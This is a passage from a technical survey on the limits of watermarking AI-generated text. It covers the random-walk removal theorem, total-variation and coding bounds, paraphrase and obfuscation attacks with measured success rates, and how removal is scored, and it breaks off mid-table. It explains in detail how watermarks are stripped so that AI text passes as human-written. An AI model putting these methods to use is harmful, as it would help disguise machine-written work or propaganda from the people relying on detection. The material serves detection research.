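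A standard theorem shows that, on a finite graph with both properties, the probability of being at each point approaches a fixed value wherever the walk began. These values form the stationary distribution, and the mixing time is the number of steps needed to get close to it.

A false positive rate of ε_pos means that the detector flags any text chosen independently of the key under at most a fraction ε_pos of the possible keys. The stationary distribution depends only on the prompt, the minimum quality and the editing tool, none of which involves the key. After enough steps, the attacker's text is therefore nearly independent of the key, and the detector misses it with a probability close to 1 − ε_pos.

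Keeping the key secret therefore does not prevent the attack. A secret key stops an attacker from identifying watermarked texts and avoiding them, but this attacker doesn't try to avoid them. Nearly all good texts must be unwatermarked, or the detector would accuse too many innocent writers, so lowering the false positive rate makes the attack more likely to succeed.

In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees success with a probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or 45% at a false positive rate of 10%, after a number of changes proportional to the mixing time divided by ε_pert. The probability is halved because Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph is well connected only for minimum qualities at or above the median of the watermarked model's output, so the proof covers only the better half of its responses. If the assumption holds for all but the worst 5% of responses and the false positive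 rate is 1%, the guaranteed success rate approaches 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%.

The published proof overlooks that the attacker's minimum quality depends on the key. The attacker never goes below the quality of the watermarked text, which the key helped determine. In a contrived scheme, the key could select one of 100 quality grades. The model would always write at that grade, and the detector would flag exactly the texts that have it. Only one key in 100 would flag any given text. But if the texts at each grade vastly outnumber all the better ones, nearly every text at least as good as the original has the original's grade, so the detector flags the endpoint of the walk. An attacker can avoid this by fixing the minimum quality before seeing the watermarked text. The result may then be somewhat worse than the original, which Zhang and colleagues allow in a relaxed version of their definition.

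### The experiment on three schemes

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on continuations of news articles, each about 200 tokens long, written by Meta's Llama-2-7B. A much weaker model, T5-XL, proposed the changes. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, rejected those that lowered the quality, with help from GPT-3.5. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the final texts with the originals. It scored +1 for a strong preference for the attacked text, −1 for a strong preference for the original and 0 otherwise.

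They attacked the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Unigram, and EXP, a distortion-free scheme by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues.

| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists with a window | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The same procedure worked on all three schemes without adaptation, as the theorem predicts. The loss of quality was small by this measure, with strong preferences for the original outnumbering those for the attacked text by seven to nine percentage points. But the measure excludes slight preferences, and the averages cover only texts from which the attack removed the watermark.

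The experiment also departs from the theorem because Zhang and colleagues stopped the walks before they had mixed. For these schemes, they scored the intermediate texts and stopped when z fell below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. If the walks had mixed, the average z would have been about zero, as in unwatermarked text. An attacker without the key could not apply that rule, but could use another one they describe, which is to stop after a set share of the words has changed. The results show that an attacker can remove these watermarks well before the walk has mixed. This is worse for the three schemes than the theorem alone, but it is weaker evidence about watermarks in general.

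### Is judging easier than writing?

Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle with the rule of thumb that verification is easier than generation. In their experiment, T5-XL could not write well by itself. When it continued 40 of the news articles, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama-2-7B's continuation every time. T5-XL still worked in the attack because other models filtered its proposals.

An attacker could even ask the watermarked model to grade the texts. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out in *Watermarking in the Sand* that a grade can be a single number or a yes or no. Such an answer has too little entropy to hold a watermark, and the attacker doesn't put it into the text anyway.

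In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption against human judgement. They collected a benchmark of 795 comparisons between watermarked texts and versions with up to 20 successive changes, then asked various models whether the changed versions had kept their quality. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on such comparisons, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged.) That judge was too expensive for long attacks, so they used a reward model instead. About a third of the altered texts that the reward model approved in the benchmark were worse than the original, according to human judges.

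With this cheaper judge, they attacked three watermarks using seven ways of altering text, from single words to whole documents. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. Ten volunteers then compared samples of the successful results with the originals, and the estimate fell to 10%.

Those averages understate the attack's strength, because a real attacker would choose the method that works best. After human review, the best method for each watermark succeeded on 18%, 23% and 49% of texts. The review was small, with at most 20 texts for each combination. An attack also counted as a failure whenever a volunteer preferred the original, which would sometimes happen even if the two texts were equally good. Still, these success rates are far below the near-certain success that the theorem guarantees for an attacker with a perfect judge.

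An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the kind of mistake a judge can miss. The watermarked article had a football player travelling "from the middle of Iowa on a bus" to Indianapolis. After ten steps, he "drove from Iowa City" down the I-35 corridor, a road that reaches neither Iowa City nor Indianapolis. After fifteen, his quoted remark "I'm not a benchwarmer" had become "I always stand out". The z-score had fallen from 7.3 to 2.8, and GPT-4 still rated the two versions as equally good. Such errors may not matter to an attacker who wants a plausible article, but they would matter to a student whose teacher checks the facts.

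### Does the walk mix?

A text's length alone is not an obstacle. A text with 100 independent choices between two words has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, but the coin-flip walk from the weather example would need only about 920 steps to have a 99% chance of revisiting every choice.

In real writing, word choices depend on one another. Suppose "It was a grey day" and "It was an overcast day" are the only two good answers. An attacker who changes one word at a time can never get from one to the other, because a strict judge rejects both "a overcast day" and "an grey day". Changing two words at once would work here, but renaming the hero of a novel might require changing hundreds of words together, since every half-finished version would be inconsistent. Harel-Canada and colleagues call groups of good texts separated in this way "islands". Their example is a story that would have to change from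 *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* without passing through a muddle of the two.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, neither an attacker nor a provider can change it without making it wrong, so it can't carry a watermark. The reply is right that many good answers must exist, but it doesn't show that small changes connect them, which the proof also requires.

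A practical attack also needs the walk to mix quickly, and a connected walk can still be slow. The usual upper bound on the mixing time is proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of step probabilities. Roughly, g is the fraction of the slowest-fading trace of the starting text that remains after each step. In the example with 100 choices, g is 0.99. For real texts, the table is far too large for anyone to compute g.

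Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore tested indirectly whether the walk mixed. They took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them for up to 1,000 steps, and asked a language model which response the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the right response in all the remaining cases.

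This is good evidence that the walks did not mix, but not that the watermarks survived, because a story can keep its characters and plot even when none of its original wording remains. In the same study, rewriting one sentence at a time brought 75% of the texts carrying one of the watermarks below the detection threshold, although the language models could still trace every text rewritten this way to its source. Mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary, because an attacker only has to randomise the features that the detector measures. For most of the schemes described so far, those are short sequences of tokens.

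A different problem arises when a language model repeatedly rewrites a whole text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly paraphrase a sentence for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The results soon alternated between two similar forms. For six models in English, the average similarity between each version and the one two rounds earlier ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. The pattern continued even when the researchers switched between four models or four prompts.

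Their procedure kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round, which favoured repetition, whereas the theorem's attacker moves at random. But the result suggests that repeated paraphrasing explores only a small part of the space of good texts. This may help explain why Harel-Canada and colleagues had little success when they made Llama-3.1-8B regenerate the whole document up to 100 times. Before any human review, that method had removed the three watermarks from 1%, 9% and 14% of texts.

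### What the attack costs

The theorem bounds the number of steps only by the mixing time, which is unknown. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is inefficient and present it as a proof of concept. They imagine a student who spends a week and hundreds of dollars having GPT-4 judge versions of one assignment.

The attack takes longer when each step changes more of the text. In the tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, altering a sentence took just under a second, so 150 steps took less than two and a half minutes. With a paraphraser that reworked several parts of the document at once, each step took 213 seconds, or about six hours for 100 steps. Computing time would deter someone who wants to remove watermarks from thousands of long texts, but not someone with a single essay and a fast editing tool.

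Newer tests of watermarks often set an explicit limit on what an attacker can do. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) limits each attacker to a set number of model calls, candidate changes or optimisation steps. A watermark that passes such a test may be useful, but it is still subject to the theorem, which applies to attackers with no such limit.

### Good answers with a different meaning

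Zhang and colleagues measure quality by how well a text answers the prompt, and they explain that the theorem would otherwise fail. If the prompt asks for a story, a provider could place the watermark in the choice of names and events, and an attacker might have to change these to remove it. If the prompt specifies the names, neither side can change them.

This measure suits an attacker who wants any good essay or any plausible piece of propaganda. But some attackers must preserve the text's meaning, such as an analyst who wants to hide that a model wrote a report but keep its findings. The theorem does not cover this case, because the set of texts with the same meaning depends on the original text, which may itself depend on the watermark key.

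*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the proof to computer programs, where an attacker has to preserve what the program does. The attacker applies rules such as renaming variables or adding and removing comments. These rules can turn a program into only some of the others that do the same job, so the programs that do that job divide into separate groups. The random walk hides which program in a group the attacker started from, but not which group it was.

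The adapted proof therefore also assumes that the detector's results on ordinary programs have the same distribution in every group, a condition called distribution consistency. The assumption is plausible for watermarks that depend on short sequences of tokens, because the rules alter so many of those sequences, and it held in 96% of the 1,620 groups they tested. They then ran standard code obfuscators, which rewrite a program without changing what it does, on watermarked Python and JavaScript. For each language, at least one obfuscator reduced detection to nearly the level of guessing in every setting. The rewritten code still worked, but much of it was hard to read, so a teacher would probably notice.

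The same reasoning applies to prose. Watermarks in word choice should be vulnerable to an attacker who rewords the text but keeps its meaning, since the same meaning can usually be worded in many ways. A watermark in the meaning itself would violate distribution consistency, and no version of this proof shows that such an attacker can remove it.

### Attackers with a good model of their own

An attacker who has an equally good model without a watermark has no reason to remove a watermark, because they can give the prompt to that model and use its answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that a removal attack counts as a success only if the attacker is significantly weaker than the watermarked model.

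Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their theorem doesn't assume that the attacker has a comparable model, and they used the T5-XL baseline to try to show that the attacker in their experiment didn't have one either. The theorem matters most for people who have weaker tools for editing and judging text and can get a high-quality answer only from the watermarked model, since anyone who can get an equally good answer elsewhere can already avoid the watermark.

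This objection can also be seen as the limiting case of the theorem. A better editing tool can make larger changes without lowering the quality, so the walk needs fewer steps. If the tool can replace the whole text with a fresh, equally good answer, the walk mixes in a single step, and the attacker no longer uses the watermarked text at all.

By 2026, anyone could download open-weight models that write far better than Llama-2-7B, the watermarked model in the 2023 experiment. These models make both assumptions easier to meet because they can judge whether a passage still fits its context and can revise several connected sentences at once. Such revisions help an attacker reach good texts that smaller edits might not reach. In the 2026 paper on sub-sentence units, the main attacker sees only the text but can run open paraphrasing models. For ordinary essays and articles, many attackers could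 skip watermark removal and generate the text with an open model. The theorem still matters for difficult tasks on which the best closed models remain clearly ahead.

Users of an open model can also weaken a watermark built into its weights. *OpenStamp* (2026), which tests several such watermarks, reports that after fine-tuning on instructions, a watermark can remain strong in general text while weakening in the model's answers to instructions. Because of the theorem, Christ and colleagues assume in their work on open models that an attacker has limited knowledge of what good language looks like. That assumption makes a proof possible, but it becomes harder to defend as attackers gain access to better models.

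Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to favour the attacker, and they offer a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. The attacker asks for a good answer that also passes an arbitrary numerical test, computed from the text, that only one text in N passes on average. If the model can comply, it has about one acceptable answer left and no freedom to add a watermark. Models in 2023 could not do this. For an essay, N is so large that trial and error would never find the answer, so the test would have to be simple enough for the model to deliberately write text that passes it. But a milder version is realistic, because every extra requirement that a model can meet leaves less entropy for the watermark.

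### What remains possible

The theorem does not rule out watermarks that survive a bounded number of edits, such as the provably robust ones in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues suggest using weak watermarks to keep AI-generated text out of training data, to trace a particular output, and to make cheating or propaganda less convenient. Many people who use a chatbot for homework will not run an attack to remove a watermark, particularly if they don't know the text has one.

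A provider could also try to make the attack require more computation. The theorem guarantees removal only after the walk has mixed, and nobody has shown that a walk through good texts mixes quickly for every scheme. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest designing watermarks around the difficulty of making many consistent, high-quality changes. Neither the mixing time nor the accuracy of future judges is known, so a claim that removing such a watermark takes a lot of computation has to rest on tests against specific attacks. Those tests would have to include attackers who know the design and build or train their tools to defeat it.

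## Statistical and coding limits on detection

The random-walk theorem requires an attacker who can judge a text's quality and make small changes to it. Other limits on detection depend instead on how closely machine text resembles human text, or on how many symbols of a text the attacker changes.

### The overlap between human and machine text

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

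The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. TV is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that the machine's text falls in the set and the probability that human text does. Suppose 30% of a model's essays end with a question, compared with 20% of human essays. If no other set shows a larger gap, TV is 0.1.

A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. At a false positive rate of x, it catches at most x + TV of the machine's texts, and never more than all of them. The area under this line gives

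AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 11% of machine text. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Some pairs of distributions reach the limit exactly. This happens, for example, when 10% of a model's output is text no human would write, the model never writes a certain 10% of what humans write, and the two otherwise match. In the essay example, the best detector reaches only 0.55.

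Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found the larger versions closer to human web text. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which hides most differences between texts.

Newer classifiers suggest that TV is still large for ordinary AI text. In Epoch AI's tests, the error rates of the two classifiers with no false positives imply a TV of at least about 0.98 for text written from a plain prompt. A detector's failure wouldn't prove that TV is small, because a better detector might exist.

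### From human text to paraphrased watermarks

A watermark increases the difference between the distributions of human and model text. With the key, a detector can catch nearly all long watermarked texts while flagging almost no human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions is close to 1 and the limit does not rule out reliable detection.

In a later paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that this is true even of ordinary models. Software usually draws tokens with a pseudorandom generator, and once its seed is fixed, the model gives only one answer to each prompt. A human would almost never write exactly that answer. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that nobody can efficiently exploit this without the seed, and they prove that the limit still holds for efficient detectors, apart from a negligible correction. Their reply works for ordinary models and for an attacker's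 own paraphrasing model, whose random numbers the provider doesn't know. It doesn't work for freshly watermarked text, because the provider's detector has the key.

They therefore apply the limit to paraphrases, comparing a paraphrasing model's rewordings of a given watermarked passage with human texts that have the same meaning. The share of paraphrases that the detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most the TV between the two distributions. If TV is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of the human texts, it catches at most 11% of the paraphrases, and it could catch more only by flagging more of the human texts.

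The damage depends on where the human versions come from. People who reworded the watermarked passage may have kept some of its word choices, so flagging their text would not be a mistake. Flagging would be a false accusation if they wrote the same content without seeing the passage. In that case, though, a paraphrase that keeps traces of the original wording would differ from the human versions, and TV could be large. The limit therefore protects an attacker only if the paraphraser has already removed most of the watermark.

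Sadasivan and colleagues' attack came close to erasing the watermark signal. They used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, to rewrite 300-token passages up to five times. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection of the green-list watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. That is still well above 1%, so some of the signal survived. Human raters gave 70% of all the paraphrases, and 61% of those from the fifth round, one of the top two marks for preserving the content.

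### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that the limit is too pessimistic because a detector can often combine many samples. Suppose an investigator has n independent samples from one source, and the TV between model and human text is δ for a single sample. The investigator finds the set of texts whose probability differs most between the model and humans, then counts how many samples fall in it. In the essay example, about 300 of 1,000 essays would end with a question if the model wrote them, and about 200 if humans did. With the threshold halfway between the two expected counts, the false positive and false negative rates are each at most e^(−nδ²/2). For δ = 0.1, 922 essays are enough to bring both below 1%.

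The TV of the whole collection is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2), which approaches 1 as n grows. Detection is therefore possible for any δ above zero, with a number of samples proportional to 1/δ². Chakraborty and colleagues present this as the number required, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. For example, if 10% of the model's outputs are ones no human would write, 44 samples are enough to detect it with 99% probability.

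Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples are rarely independent or plentiful. Sentences in one document are related, a teacher can't ask a student for many versions of an essay, and a bot's operator may mix in human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem, which covers dependent samples, adds a term proportional to (1/δ)Σ(c_j − 1)ρ_j to the number of samples needed, where c_j is the number of samples on topic j and ρ_j measures how strongly they depend on one another. For a document on a single topic, ignoring constant factors, this term grows faster than the document once ρ exceeds δ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee detection at any length.

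The experiments used detectors that classify text by its style. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing lowered another classifier's performance by about 15%, but that classifier still did better on longer text. Neither result shows that a watermark survives paraphrasing.

For a watermark, the question is whether the paraphrase still contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the detector's threshold is z = 4:

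| Green tokens after paraphrasing | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1,200 |
| 26% | 30,000 |
| 25% | No length is enough |

More text helps when the paraphraser leaves a steady surplus and the investigator has plenty to test, such as thousands of posts from one account. If a person wrote half the posts, the surplus halves and the investigator needs four times as much text. A single 500-word essay is too short in all three cases.

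Paraphrasing may also weaken a watermark unevenly, editing some regions heavily and leaving a strong signal in others. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) therefore proposes scoring a text in overlapping windows. A longer text then offers more chances to find an intact stretch, but the threshold has to account for the number of windows searched.

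Paraphrasing can leave very little of a watermark's signal. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports that, in its paraphrasing tests, watermark detection was 50.0% accurate for Aaronson's scheme and 51.5% accurate for one setting of the green-list scheme, both close to guessing. Binoculars, a detector that uses no watermark, reached 77.5% on the texts with Aaronson's watermark, and combining it with watermark detection raised accuracy only to 77.6%. A small watermark signal could still exist in such texts, but detecting it might take far more text than is available.

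### The coding threshold

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, measure an attack by the share of symbols it changes. They reduce a watermark to a "zero-bit tamper-detection code" (zero-bit because it carries no message). A secret key determines a codeword of n symbols from an alphabet of q symbols. The decoder labels the codeword "valid", an altered codeword "tampered", and anything unrelated to the key "invalid". The code is sound if, for any string chosen without the key, the decoder almost always returns "invalid".

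Any sound and robust watermark provides such a code. The codeword is the watermarked response to a fixed prompt. The decoder runs the watermark detector and returns "tampered" if the detector flags the text and "invalid" otherwise. It never returns "valid", but the proof doesn't require that label. Any limit on these codes therefore also applies to watermarks.

The threshold is a share of 1 − 1/q of the symbols, where q is the alphabet size, or one half for bits. If an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one, each new symbol has a 1/q chance of matching the old one, so about 1 − 1/q of them change. The result is a random string with no trace of the key. Soundness requires the decoder to label it "invalid", but robustness requires "tampered", and the decoder can return only one label.

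An attack that replaces every bit of a 1,000-bit codeword with a random one changes about 500 bits, and the chance that it changes more than 550 is below one in a thousand. No scheme can therefore guarantee detection against every attack that changes slightly more than half the bits. Tolerating more false positives doesn't restore the guarantee, because a detector that flags half of all unrelated strings still misses about half of the randomised ones. The result relies on no cryptographic assumption, and the attacker needs only a source of random symbols.

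Some larger changes remain detectable. Inverting every bit changes 100% of them, but a detector could invert the string again and find the codeword.

Francati and colleagues use a very simple code to show that the threshold is exact. A random string serves as both the key and the codeword, and the decoder counts the positions where a given string differs from it. With 1,000 bits and a cutoff of 450 differences, the decoder accepts any version of the codeword with up to 450 changed bits, however the attacker chose them. An unrelated string differs in about 500 positions and has less than a one in a thousand chance of falling within the cutoff. For larger alphabets, the codeword must be long compared with the alphabet size q.

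This code is not a usable watermark, because the model would have to output the key. But the pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn, which hide the pattern, also tolerate random flips of any constant share of bits below one half. No code can improve on that limit in this setting.

The proven tolerance for insertions and deletions is much lower, and detection can be slow. For the permuted code of Christ and colleagues, the bound on the detector's running time is a power of the security parameter. The exponent grows as 1/α⁴, where α is the entropy per token, so halving the entropy multiplies the exponent by 16.

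For text, the threshold depends on what counts as a symbol. If the symbols are tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is 99.998%, and an attacker who replaces tokens at random produces gibberish long before reaching it. But a green-list detector uses only the colour of each token, so if the green and red lists are of equal size, an attacker has to randomise only the two colours. A fluent paraphrase can do this if its new words are no more likely to be green than red.

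### A cropped picture

Francati and colleagues also tested an image watermark based on a pseudorandom code. The watermark sets the signs of the 16,384 numbers that the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. To read the watermark, software estimates those numbers from the picture and tries to correct the errors.

The watermark survived noise, blur and colour changes, which flipped at most 26% of the signs, and heavy JPEG compression, which flipped 32%. Francati and colleagues then cut 15 pixels from each side of a 512 × 512 picture and enlarged the rest to the original size. The picture looked almost unchanged, but about half the signs flipped, and the decoder failed in every one of more than a thousand tests.

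They acknowledge that cropping and resizing is not the random corruption their theorem describes. In the example they analyse, 48.07% of the 16,384 signs flipped, which is still below the threshold and about 316 fewer than half. If the errors were independent, someone who knew the exact codeword would see nearly five standard deviations more matches than expected by chance. But the actual decoder doesn't know the codeword and has to reconstruct it.

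The attack also seems to have misaligned the watermark without destroying it. When the researchers cropped the picture and filled the missing border with black instead of enlarging what remained, only 16.7% of the signs flipped. Shrinking and re-enlarging a whole picture flipped about 12%. A detector might therefore recover the watermark by guessing the crop and reversing it, though the researchers did not test this.

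Text has a similar alignment problem, since a single deletion near the start can make about half of the later bits disagree with the original. Some codes can handle such shifts, so a high position-by-position error rate does not prove that a text watermark is gone. The image test also does not measure what a paraphraser does to word choices. Francati and colleagues remark that removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content. The DIPPER results support the claim that the edits must be extensive, but most raters thought those paraphrases preserved the content well.

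### How the limits compare

Sato, Takezawa and colleagues (2023), in *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks*, proved another impossibility theorem. If a watermark changes a text only slightly and the detector never flags the model's unwatermarked text, a single function can erase the watermark without the key and with little loss of quality. The function could, for example, replace each text with the nearest one that the unwatermarked model can write.

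The theorem requires zero false positives, which excludes most of the watermarks described so far. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary could write any text, and a detector with no false positives on that model's output could never flag anything. The theorem applies to the watermark that Sato and colleagues propose, which replaces ordinary spaces with Unicode characters that look the same, but anyone can erase that watermark by restoring the ordinary spaces.

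| Limit | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Quality after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (Zhang and colleagues) | The attacker can judge quality and make small changes, and the walk mixes | The attacker can remove any watermark | Good, if the judge is accurate |
| Total variation (Sadasivan and colleagues) | Paraphrases closely resemble human texts with the same meaning | Detection exceeds false positives by at most TV | Depends on the paraphraser |
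| Coding threshold (Francati and colleagues) | The attacker may replace symbols at random | No guarantee holds above a share of 1 − 1/q | Ignored; the text may become gibberish |
| Universal eraser (Sato and colleagues) | The watermark changes little, and there are no false positives | One function erases the watermark without the key | Slightly lower |

Longer text weakens only the total-variation limit, and only if each additional passage still carries some signal. Once a random walk has mixed, the attacked text is nearly independent of the key, so collecting more of it adds almost no signal. In the coding model, a longer codeword makes the threshold sharper, because the share of symbols changed by random replacement stays closer to 1 − 1/q.

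## How watermark removal is scored

Researchers have to measure how often a real paraphraser removes a real watermark, because none of these limits predicts it. They usually report a single figure, such as "the attack removed the watermark from 75% of texts". That figure depends on the detector's threshold, the length and subject of the texts, how the researchers judged quality, and whether they measured removal and quality on the same texts.

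### One attack, four removal rates

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a paraphraser leaves 35% of a text's tokens green. A text of T tokens then has an expected z-score of 0.1√T/0.433, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The detector misses the following shares of the paraphrased texts:

| Text length | Threshold z = 2.33 (1% false positives) | Threshold z = 4 (0.003% false positives) |
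|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 20% | 75% |
| 600 tokens | 0.1% | 7% |

The watermark and the attack are the same in all four cases, yet a developer and a critic could truthfully report opposite results, the developer that the watermark almost always survives and the critic that the attack usually removes it.

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested nine attacks on 100 texts with the Unigram watermark and counted a removal only if the z-score fell below zero. The best attack, a paraphrasing model called Pegasus, succeeded on 23% of texts, and the paper judged Unigram the most resistant of the three schemes it tested. But the unwatermarked texts had a mean score of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 1.39, so a detector with a threshold of zero would flag roughly a third of such texts, too many for any provider to use it. The highest score after the Pegasus attack was 3.54, so a detector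 with a threshold of 4 would have missed every text.

For SynthID-Text, they counted the watermark as removed if a text's average score fell below 0.5, although about half of their unwatermarked texts score above that. By this count, Pegasus succeeded on 14% of texts and synonym replacement on 11%. If the scores are roughly normal, a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.522. Pegasus would then succeed on about a third of texts and synonym replacement on about 90%, which reverses their order. Synonym replacement also raised grammatical errors from about 2 to 24 per text, so few of those removals would be useful.

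Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports that the green-list watermark kept an AUROC of 0.90 after Mistral-7B, a small open model, had rewritten the text. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

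### Thresholds from theory and from human text

A developer can calculate the threshold from theory or choose one that flags a fixed percentage of human texts in a sample. Calculating it takes less work, but the theory's assumptions may not hold for real writing.

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, checked the theory on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten different keys, which gave a million results for each setting. Earlier researchers had used about 500 texts. The z-test flagged far more passages than it should have. One passage with a long run of repeated formatting symbols had a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Replacing the normal approximation with exact tests narrowed the gap between theory and results, and counting each repeated token sequence only once almost closed it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks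 for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that skipping repeats corrects the error.

The size of the error depends on the language. Wang and Li scored human texts of up to 400 characters with a threshold of z = 3, for which theory predicts 0.135% false positives:

| Human text | Counting every occurrence | Counting each sequence once |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| German web text | 0.63% | 0.08% |
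| Chinese web text | 1.31% | 0.08% |

A developer who tested the uncorrected detector only on English would not discover that it wrongly flags Chinese text at nearly ten times the predicted rate.

Theoretical false positive rates can be wrong for reasons other than repetition. *ChainMark* (2026) reports that its unwatermarked texts produce extreme scores more often than a normal distribution would, and it recommends a threshold measured on real text for false positive rates of 0.5% or lower. In *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), the false positive rate measured on human text exceeds the theoretical upper bound in seven of eight settings. The predicted rate can also be too high. In *TANGO* (2026), natural text scores −0.46 on average instead of zero, so the detector flags less of it than predicted.

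Searching for several watermarks increases false positives, as *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) explains. If a provider gives each of 1,000 users a separate key and tests a text against every key, with independent tests and a 0.1% false positive rate for each, an unwatermarked text has a 63% chance of matching at least one key.

Calibration on human text avoids these assumptions, provided the sample resembles the texts the detector will be used on. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) sets thresholds for two methods at the 99th percentile of scores on 4,000 human web texts. On other human-written text, the false positive rates were 0.90% and 1.20%, close to the intended 1%. A detector may also have to leave some machine-written text unflagged, so *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) calibrates its threshold on four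 sources of text that should not be flagged.

### How many human texts are enough

Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 human texts. If its true false positive rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 0.3% with 95% confidence, so it doesn't support a claim of 0.1%. That claim would require about 3,000 human texts without a false alarm, and a claim of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000. *TANGO* reports no false alarms in 500 texts and, using a slightly stricter calculation, says the true rate could still be 0.74%.

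Small samples also make it hard to compare thresholds. Zhao and colleagues observed no false positives for Unigram at either z = 6 or z = 7. On text from GPT2-XL, the higher threshold cut detection from 94.3% to 83.2%. In theory, it should also have reduced false positives, but their sample was too small to show a reduction.

Calibrating on a small sample has a similar problem. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 human texts, the true false positive rate averages about 1% but has a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. A threshold that is too low by chance makes the watermark look harder to remove than it would be at the stated rate.

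Theory is least reliable at very low false positive rates, where calibration also needs the most human text. The *Lagrange* paper tests 6,791 human texts and acknowledges that this is too few to check its predicted rates of one in 100,000 and below. Checking the error rates that providers publish for deployed watermarks likewise requires a sample large enough for the rate claimed.

### Removal and quality on the same texts

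An attacker needs text that is both unwatermarked and good, but many studies report the removal rate and the average quality separately. Suppose one attack removes 95% of watermarks and keeps 40% of texts at an acceptable quality, while another removes 75% and keeps 90%. If removal and quality are independent, the first attack succeeds on 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of texts and the second on 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%, so the second is much more useful despite its lower removal rate.

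The two outcomes are probably not independent, because the texts that an attack changes most are more likely to lose both the watermark and their quality. Without the assumption of independence, the first attack's success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 40%, and the second's from 65% to 75%. The range can be much wider: an attack that removes the watermark from 70% of texts and keeps 60% acceptable could succeed on anywhere from 30% to 60% of them. Finding the actual rate requires counting the texts that both lose the watermark and remain acceptable.

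*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this count for six watermarks: the green-list scheme, Unigram, SynthID-Text, two distortion-free schemes (Unbiased Watermark and DIP), and SIR, in which a neural network selects the tokens to favour based on the preceding text. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated the texts from 100 web passages to continue, 100 general instructions and 100 requests for book reports. The five main attacks, which never use the detector, produced 26,096 texts.

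An attack succeeds on a text if the detector flagged the original, misses the altered version, and an open grading model called Prometheus gives that version at least 3 out of 5. The joint success rate is the share of all texts that meet these conditions. The averages for web text are:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Removed, share of detected texts | Removed, share of all texts | Removed with quality kept, share of all texts |
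|---|---|---|---|---|
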